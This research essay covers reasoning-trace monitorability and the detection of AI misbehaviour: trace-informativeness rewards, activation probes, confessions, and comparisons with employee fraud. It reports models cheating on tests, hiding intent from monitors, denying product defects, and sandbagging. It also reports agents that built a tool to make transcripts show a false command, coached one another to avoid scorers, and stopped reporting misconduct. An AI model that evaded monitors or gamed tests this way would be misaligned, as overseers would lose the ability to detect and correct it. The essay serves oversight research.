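The monitorability tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to keep reasoning traces useful. A developer can accept this tax by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, or by not shortening a model's reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of shortening it. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a penalty on longer responses that applied only when all eight of its attempts at a question were correct. The monitorability score in the table is the square root of the product of legibility and coverage, each scored from 0 to 4.

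| | Before | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average trace, hard science questions | 71 sentences | 24 sentences |
| Monitorability score, hard science questions | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| Accuracy, hard science questions | 50% | 44% |
| Accuracy, competition mathematics | 78% | 59% |

Keeping the long traces would mean generating about three times as much reasoning. But the shortened model was also less accurate, so the extra text improved accuracy as well as monitorability. Shortening also made the model follow instructions about how to reason roughly twice as often, even after adjusting for trace length.

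Changes in architecture could greatly increase the speed or capability that developers must give up to keep models monitorable. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns about models that do more of their reasoning internally and agents that exchange internal numbers instead of written messages. It proposes that companies exploring such designs publish evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture and training. A company that rejected a faster or more capable design to preserve monitorability would be at a disadvantage if its competitors adopted that design.

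### Rewarding traces that predict the output

A model may also write an informative trace and then do something else. Anwar and colleagues cite coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete because it lacked the necessary tools. The model identified the problem in its trace and often discussed telling the user, but it could still present unverified work as finished in its final response.

Monitoring works better when the reasoning trace closely matches the output. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the monitor correctly flagged exploits when the models had drafted their answers in the trace. A developer can encourage this match by rewarding traces for their mutual information with the output. Anwar and colleagues had earlier used this reward to protect traces when training models against a monitor.

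Suppose that half of a model's programs cheat and half are honest. Before reading the trace, a monitor can only guess, as with a coin toss, and its uncertainty is one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which reading the trace reduces that uncertainty:

I(*o*; *z*) = H(*o*) − H(*o* | *z*),

where *o* is the output, *z* is the trace and H measures uncertainty in bits. If each trace either mentions cheating or doesn't, the possibilities include:

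| When the trace mentions cheating | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Before half of the cheats and half of the honest programs | 0 bits |
| Before 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest programs | 0.53 bits |
| Before every cheat and no honest program | 1 bit |
| Before every honest program and no cheat | 1 bit |

In the last case, the traces predict the output perfectly, but their wording would mislead anyone who took it literally. Mutual information is also zero if the model always cheats, because there is no uncertainty for the trace to remove. The actual reward is based on the full text of each program, so a trace can still receive some reward for predicting which cheat comes next.

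*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses this reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage uses no monitor and doesn't reward the model for completing the task. It caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces for each question, so that training concentrates on the rest. It also penalizes the model if the same trace starts to lead to different outputs. This penalty discourages the model from inventing a private code, which would require giving existing phrases new meanings.

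### Three models with damaged traces

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons. The first was the version of gpt-oss-120b with shortened traces. On the science questions, further training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the monitorability and kept 73% of the reduction.

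The figure for science is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An appendix table gives the repaired model a monitorability score of 3.465, slightly below the main text's 3.480 for the model before repair. The two scores may come from different scoring runs, but the discrepancy makes the size of the recovery uncertain.

The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on short Python programs while evading a monitor. The table shows the results per 100 attempts at new problems, with and without the penalty for changing what a reasoning trace leads to.

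| | Before repair | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 11 | 21 | 49 |
| Cheats flagged | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Cheats missed | 85 | 5 | 17 |
| False alarms | Fewer than 1 | 19 | 3 |

The monitor missed the fewest cheats when there was no penalty, but it raised many more false alarms and the model usually failed the task. With the penalty, the model succeeded honestly more than four times as often as before.

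Most of the improvement came from replacing cheating with honest work, though the remaining cheats also became easier to detect. To find out why, the researchers gave the original model reasoning traces from the repaired model and let it write the code. It solved 48% of the problems honestly with those traces, compared with 12% with its own. The original model could already write honest code, and the training made it more likely to produce reasoning that led to such code.

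The third model was another version of gpt-oss-120b, playing a customer support agent for an invented company, NovaTech. Customers asked whether a product had a known defect, and the model could see internal reports confirming that it did. Researchers had first trained the model on synthetic documents that taught it to deny defects, then on documents describing a monitor that would check its reasoning for plans to deny defects. After the second stage, the model tended to argue in its reasoning that it should answer "no" because there was no public notice of the defect.

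The repaired model denied known defects in 25% of its answers, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of those denials, up from 40%. Without the penalty, the denials stopped. The denial rate under the penalty fell to 14% by step 500 but rose to 25% at step 700, and the runs differed considerably.

The method also helped with models that had not been deliberately damaged. On three collections of harmful requests, two monitors read partial traces and predicted whether a small DeepSeek model would give an unsafe response. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, to between 66% and 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so the monitors still made many mistakes, even with the improved traces.

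### Whether a model could game the new reward

This method puts the trace under the optimization pressure that leaving it ungraded was meant to avoid. Anwar and colleagues argue that their reward is safer than one based on a monitor's verdict because it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. After they controlled for length, the model with shortened reasoning was also not noticeably better at controlling its reasoning on request.

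But the repaired models weren't put under new pressure to evade a monitor, so nobody knows how long the repair would last. The penalty doesn't rule out private codes either, since a larger model might find one that earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

A simpler way to earn the reward is to write more. On questions about ethical disputes, the average trace from gpt-oss-20b grew from 33 sentences to 61 after 50 steps and to 109 after 100. The researchers chose the 50-step version after seeing how wordy the later one had become. Slightly more traces contained at least one passage that measurably changed the probability of the final answer, so the extra text wasn't all filler, but such passages made up a smaller share of the reasoning.

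The reward also depends on what the model produces, which may not reveal why the model produced it. An agent could describe a change to a test file in complete detail, present it as routine maintenance and still score well. A monitor would then have good evidence of the action but would have to infer the motive.

### Reading internal activity

A developer can also look for signs of cheating in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe, which gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

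score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are values the probe learns from labelled examples. A high score suggests that the model is cheating. The calculation costs very little, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and enough examples of cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) gets its examples by training one version of a model entirely on exploits and another on none. It then tests a detector based on these two versions on other versions whose training data mixed exploits with ordinary examples.

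A model's internal activity may remain informative after its reasoning trace no longer is. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reproduced concealment on open models in two environments. One used short Python problems that the model could solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, it could earn the reward only by cheating. In both, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces that fooled the monitor, but probes reading the models' activations during reasoning kept high recall. The study also found that cheating weakened the connection between the models' internal activity while reasoning and while answering.

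In Anwar and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests, a probe predicted unsafe responses better than either text monitor on all three collections, before and after the new training. The probe's balanced accuracy rose from 69–74% to 74–80% with the training. Training that makes the trace more informative may therefore help both probes and text monitors.

However, some probes seem to rely heavily on what the model has written. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes meant to detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case of misconduct higher than a random honest one. On a 100-point scale, guessing gives an AUROC of 50. When the researchers removed text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or passages of reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points.

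The researchers also trained models to misbehave without writing about it. On these models, the probe for bias scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the ordinary test. The probe for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51, so it was almost useless without written evidence.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The ICML study covered cheating on programming tasks, and its models may still have represented the exploit internally while writing about something else. A model that gives biased answers from learned habit may have much less to represent. Before relying on a probe, a developer would have to test it on exploits that the model doesn't mention, since a text monitor is likely to miss those.

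Using a probe's score in training creates the same problem as using a text monitor's verdict. *Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can escape such a probe. Its internal activity can change so that the probe no longer detects the deception, or it can write a justification that lowers the score. In one example, a model asked for a function that calculates a sum of cubes writes one that always returns 28, the answer to the visible test, and describes this as "simple and effective" in its explanation.

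### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model afterwards what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty and completeness. Admitting to an exploit doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward it gained and earn more by admitting it.

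In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect confessions to be honest even when the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with an exploit, so cheating earns more. If a false denial would also fool the judge of the confession half the time, admitting the exploit is still the better choice as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the exploit.

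OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It didn't meet the requirement, but it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make it look as if it had. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. As training continued, the model's main answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted nearly every failure to follow the instructions, even though the same weak judge graded the confessions.

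Across OpenAI's tests for misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This isn't the share of violations that went unadmitted, which depends on how often the model broke its instructions:

- if it did so in half of all cases, it left about 9% of its violations unadmitted (4.4 / 50);
- if it did so in a tenth of them, it left 44% unadmitted (4.4 / 10).

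OpenAI found that most violations the model didn't confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes it hadn't noticed. These are less worrying than lies, but a firm that relied on confessions would still miss them.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it was much more likely after training to state that it had failed to meet an objective, whereas before training it more often expressed uncertainty. The results for sandbagging seemed to get worse. In most of those failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. A reasoning trace might have revealed that motive.

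A monitor given only the confession often did worse than one that read the trace, though in some tests confessions improved the monitorability score. Many of those tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal. A confession also covers what the developer thought to ask about, while a trace can expose problems nobody anticipated. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no trace, so they could become more valuable if traces continue to deteriorate.

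Barak and colleagues' argument is weakest for subtle exploits. In the LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, one commenter imagines tampering that the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time. If the model confesses, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model would then lose its reward 50 times as often by confessing as by keeping quiet. The commenter suggests a large bonus for confessing the most serious problem. One of the confession researchers replied that they were exploring more powerful judges and had added a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering.

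Another commenter doubted that a model aware enough to keep an exploit out of its trace would admit it in a confession. The researcher answered that training might make honesty in confessions a reflex the model can't suppress. He conceded, though, that a model might learn to write misleading material beforehand to distort its confession. OpenAI tested models that mostly had no such strategy, so its results don't settle the disagreement.

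Confessions could still help with the exploits that models admit. Because the judge doesn't need to know in advance whether a model cheated, a developer can collect confessions on ordinary training tasks as well as on special tests. A commenter in the same discussion suggested treating confessions as bug reports. If a model confesses to passing a task by exploiting the grader, the developer can fix the grader before training makes the exploit more common.

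## Employees and models compared

A developer can let a model keep the reward for an exploit as long as the model admits to it. If a bank let employees keep their bonuses for opening fake accounts as long as they confessed, they would soon open many more. Employees and models differ in several ways like this, and some of the differences make models harder to catch.

### The record of intent and its readers

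An employee's plan to game a target usually exists only in the employee's head. The LIBOR traders wrote theirs down because they needed someone else to act on it. A model writes out reasoning as it works, so its plan can end up in writing even when no one else is involved. The main exception is an exploit so simple that the model can carry it out without written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra can do more work without written reasoning than earlier models could.

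The developer can keep the whole record of a model's reasoning, but outsiders see much less of it. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI protected its trade secrets by letting METR publish only 30 snippets of raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. By contrast, Britain's financial regulator could print the Barclays traders' messages word for word.

Within AI developers, other models read much of the reasoning that models write down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one leading AI agent typically monitors another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes these monitors as now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and adds that developers often build them from their own internal models. A monitor can therefore be a near-copy of the agent it checks,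 unlike a bank's internal auditors, who share an employer with the people they audit but aren't copies of them. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use and can be trusted.

The problem in the Hugging Face case was that OpenAI had no reasoning monitors running on the evaluations involved. The agents on the message board saw the attack while other agents were still planning it. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* that OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

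### What punishment teaches

When a bank fires a teller for opening false accounts, the remaining staff may stop cheating or take more care to avoid being caught. Fraud statistics can't show which is more common, because they leave out cheating that goes undetected. At Wells Fargo, employees kept opening false accounts despite years of dismissals.

In training, the developer adjusts a model that cheated rather than dismissing it, which can teach the model to hide its intent, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. To avoid a dismissed colleague's mistake, an employee has to work out how the bank caught the colleague, but a model doesn't have to work out how the monitor catches cheating, because training strengthens any cheating the monitor misses.

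The developer does have one advantage over the bank, which can't repeat a year under a different bonus scheme. The developer can train the same model twice, with and without the penalty, and compare the results.

### How concealment spreads

Every copy of a model has the habits the model learned in training. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one research model, so a single flaw in its training could affect more than a thousand agents at once. Bank tellers in different branches have to work out separately how to hide a false account or learn it from one another, and each time one teaches another, the bank gains a possible witness.

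Developers also benefit from the copies of a model being identical. Tests on one copy are evidence about all of them, at least in similar circumstances, whereas an audit of one bank teller reveals little about the next, and a successful correction to the model reaches every copy.

Habits may also pass from one model to its successors. Pachocki and his co-authors studied how model-generated data affects controllability, and the effect suggests that concealment might spread through such data.

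Agents can also pick up gaming from one another while they work, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, each coding problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that even agents based on small open models could induce stronger closed models to cheat.

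The influence of seeing a cheat accepted seems to fade quickly, whereas a habit from training lasts as long as the model does. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if the first agent hadn't.

The Hugging Face agents also taught one another how to conceal what they did. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, then posted a tool for this on the message board for others to try. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at flags the group had already worked out, because a scorer might find them in the newcomers' transcripts. An experienced employee might coach a new colleague similarly, but probably not in writing. METR could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them.

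### Whether agents report one another

Tips expose more workplace fraud than any other method, and more than half of them come from employees. AI agents that work together are also well placed to notice gaming, but evidence on whether they report it is mixed.

In the most encouraging result, from the experiments with faulty tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the OpenAI models copied the cheat instead. Claude reported the test rather than the teammate, and the instructions told agents to explain why if they couldn't complete a task. But a developer who learns about a faulty test can fix it for everyone.

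The same study shows that a warning can reduce cheating if it comes early enough. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The experimenters arranged these warnings, so the figures do not measure how often agents would give them.

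Reporting misconduct also helps only if someone acts on the report. Casheekar and Tangirala describe a research collective of 100 agents that tried to prove mathematical conjectures. Some agents complained about fraudulent proofs, but the fraud continued because nobody was monitoring the complaint channel during the run and the agents had no tool for removing a false proof. In the Hugging Face transcripts, METR found no agent that had even tried to alert a human.

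Training agents as a team may make them less willing to report. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run small organisations in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. The agents share one set of weights and one collective reward, and each can read any teammate's full trace, which is far better access than a human colleague has. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training.

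| Scenario | What the researchers counted | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less |
| Other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% |
| Engineers had to sign a doctored safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 53% |

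The agents stopped reporting to anyone outside, except in the third scenario, where reporting fell to 36% and then largely recovered. But they didn't become more willing to misbehave. None took control or joined the attack, and at every point at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't train a comparison model to check.

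Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% or more of the cyberattack runs, even when none did. A monitor reading the traces could therefore have learned of the attack from agents that decided not to report it. By step 200, the share of runs in which any agent considered reporting the attack had fallen to 70%.

### Why a team of copies may stay silent

An agent that confesses to its own exploit can keep its reward, but it may lose that reward if it reports a teammate. If the whole team earns a reward for each completed task, a report that stops a task deprives every agent of that reward, including the one that made the report. Casheekar and Tangirala studied what happens when an auditor tries to correct this incentive to stay silent by fining agents that don't report unsafe work.

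In their simplest case, *k* agents witness each unsafe task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting. All the agents share one policy, which gives each the same probability *p* of staying silent, and they decide independently. If *B* is the total reward for the unsafe tasks and *D* the team's expected fines when everyone stays silent, the expected reward is

J(*p*) = *Bpᵏ* − *Dp*.

Suppose the task reward *B* is 1, the fines *D* total 1.5 if everyone stays silent, and there are *k* = 4 witnesses. The team gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if everyone stays silent and 0 if everyone reports. Reporting is the better policy, but training changes behaviour in small steps. If each witness starts to report 10% of the time, all four stay silent, and the task goes ahead, only 66% of the time. The team loses about a third of its task reward but avoids only a tenth of its fines, so its total falls to about −0.69.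 Training therefore pushes the team back toward silence. The team would learn to report only if each witness started out silent less than about 72% of the time, or if the fines were more than four times the task reward.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. They counted a team as recovered if it stopped at least 99% of unsafe tasks and still completed at least 90% of legitimate ones. When the agents shared one network but decided independently, none of 48 teams recovered. When the witnesses of each task used separate networks, 9 of 48 did. All 48 recovered when the agents shared both a network and a single random draw, so that they all reported or all stayed silent.

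These were tiny networks in a one-step game, so the figures don't apply to language models. But the reasoning suggests a disadvantage of using copies of a model to monitor other copies. Employees who witness the same fraud decide separately, and one of them can learn to speak up while the others stay silent.

One remedy is modeled on the rewards that the US government pays to whistleblowers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving agents a bounty for reporting others once a human or automated overseer has verified the report. Other agents would only observe, with no task of their own to protect. Agents could game the bounty too by filing false reports, so the scheme depends on the overseer's ability to check them.

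### One third and 95%

The best estimate is that about a third of corporate fraud comes to light, while GPT-4o caught 95% of a coding model's exploits when it could read that model's reasoning. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that models are almost three times as easy to catch.

| | One third of frauds | 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Alleged misreporting by large companies | Two exploits in one model's coding tasks |
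| A single case | A company's misconduct, which may last for years | One attempt at a task |
| Who is looking | Auditors, journalists, regulators and others | One monitor with written instructions |
| True number of cases | Unknown | Known from a text search |
| Hidden cases | Estimated from the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's clients | Left out, if they involve any other exploit |

Dyck and colleagues point out that the one third is also an upper bound. The 95% isn't a bound on anything beyond the two exploits.

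The Chicago study is a closer human comparison for the 95% figure, because Jacob and Levitt also knew the true number of cases when they tested their method on answers they had altered themselves. But their method used only the answers, so it resembles an action-only monitor.

Estimating a figure for AI agents comparable to the one third would require a sudden increase in scrutiny of them, and something like that happened after the Hugging Face attack. *Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article by O'Keefe and Winter (2026), describes a run of similar incidents that came to light afterwards, some of them older than the attack. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, so misconduct by agents can evidently stay hidden for months. However, nobody can calculate a detection rate from these incidents, because there was no comparison group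 of agents that escaped the extra scrutiny.

### A formula for both

The benefit of a written record depends on how much misconduct gets into it and how much of that a monitor catches. Let *v* be the share of exploits that the trace mentions, *r* the recall on those, and *a* the recall on the rest. Then

share caught = *v* × *r* + (1 − *v*) × *a*.

The more *r* exceeds *a*, the more a fall in *v* costs.

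The table below combines figures from different systems for illustration. The values of *v* come from the small training run in which Google accidentally penalized the trace. The 0.95 for *r* and the 0.60 for *a* come from OpenAI's coding model. The 0.20 is invented to represent exploits that are harder to see in the actions.

| | *a* = 0.60 | *a* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Google's run, *v* = 0.888 | 91% caught | 87% caught |
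| End of Google's run, *v* = 0.636 | 82% caught | 68% caught |

Missed exploits rise from 9 to 18 per 100 in the first column and from 13 to 32 in the second. A developer can therefore tolerate some loss of candour only if it has good hidden tests and doesn't rely on the trace.

The 0.60 is a rough stand-in because it is the action-only monitor's recall on all the exploits, not just those the trace left out. Unmentioned exploits may be easier to catch if they are short, obvious commands, but they may also be harder to catch because innocent-looking reasoning can mislead a monitor, as in the research Brodsky describes.

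For employees, *v* is the share of schemes that someone puts in writing in records the firm keeps. It is close to zero for a teller working alone, so the bank depends on *a*, which comes from tips, audits and customer complaints. The LIBOR traders had a high *v*, but *r* was close to zero for years because nobody was reading their messages. A developer that stores its traces without running a monitor is in the same position.

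### What a trace can prove

To prove fraud, a lawyer normally has to show that someone deliberately misrepresented something and that the misrepresentation mattered. Dyck and colleagues could measure misrepresentation and set a threshold for how much it mattered, but they couldn't establish intent. All of their securities cases ended in settlements, partly because executives' insurance doesn't pay if a court convicts them. So for most of the corporate frauds in the statistics, nobody has proved that anyone meant to deceive.

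A reasoning trace can provide some of the missing evidence of intent. The model writes it before or during the act, so hindsight can't affect it, and usually doesn't write it for an investigator. The trace may show that the model knew the rule, considered an honest solution and chose the exploit. A teacher whose pupils all answered "C" can give an innocent explanation that nobody can disprove, but such an explanation is much harder to believe when a model has written that exiting early was "unnatural" but might pass the tests.

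O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. They call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy", which implies something about what the agents knew and wanted. METR could say a good deal about both because the agents had written them down. Taylor and colleagues consider working out what happened in an incident to be part of oversight, so less informative traces would make incidents harder to investigate as well as to detect.

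One objection is that a reasoning trace differs from a confession. Someone who confesses is telling another person what they did and can answer questions about it. A trace is working text, in which a model can write down a bad idea it never acts on or give a reason that had no influence on what it did.

The objection is strongest against relying on a clean trace, meaning one that contains no admission. In a hypothetical case, an investigator thinks a model is equally likely to have broken a test deliberately or by mistake. Suppose the trace contains an admission in 1% of mistakes and in either 60% or 20% of deliberate cases.

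| Admissions in deliberate cases | Chance it was deliberate, with an admission | Chance it was deliberate, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |

As models disclose less of their reasoning, an admission of deliberate cheating remains strong evidence, but the absence of one is evidence of almost nothing. Reduced disclosure would therefore hurt a developer trying to clear a model of deliberate cheating more than one trying to prove it.

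Investigators can also test a model's stated reason by running the model again with one detail changed, which isn't possible with an employee. In the experiments with faulty tests, agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. When the experimenters added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The drop supported the stated reason but also showed that it was incomplete, since most agents still copied the cheat. The experimenters consider such experiments better evidence than the agents' own reasoning, which can omit the real cause.

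A court can fine the developer, but even a clear admission by the model doesn't show what the developer knew. The monitor's records may be better evidence of that knowledge. If a monitor flagged an exploit months before a client was harmed, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known.
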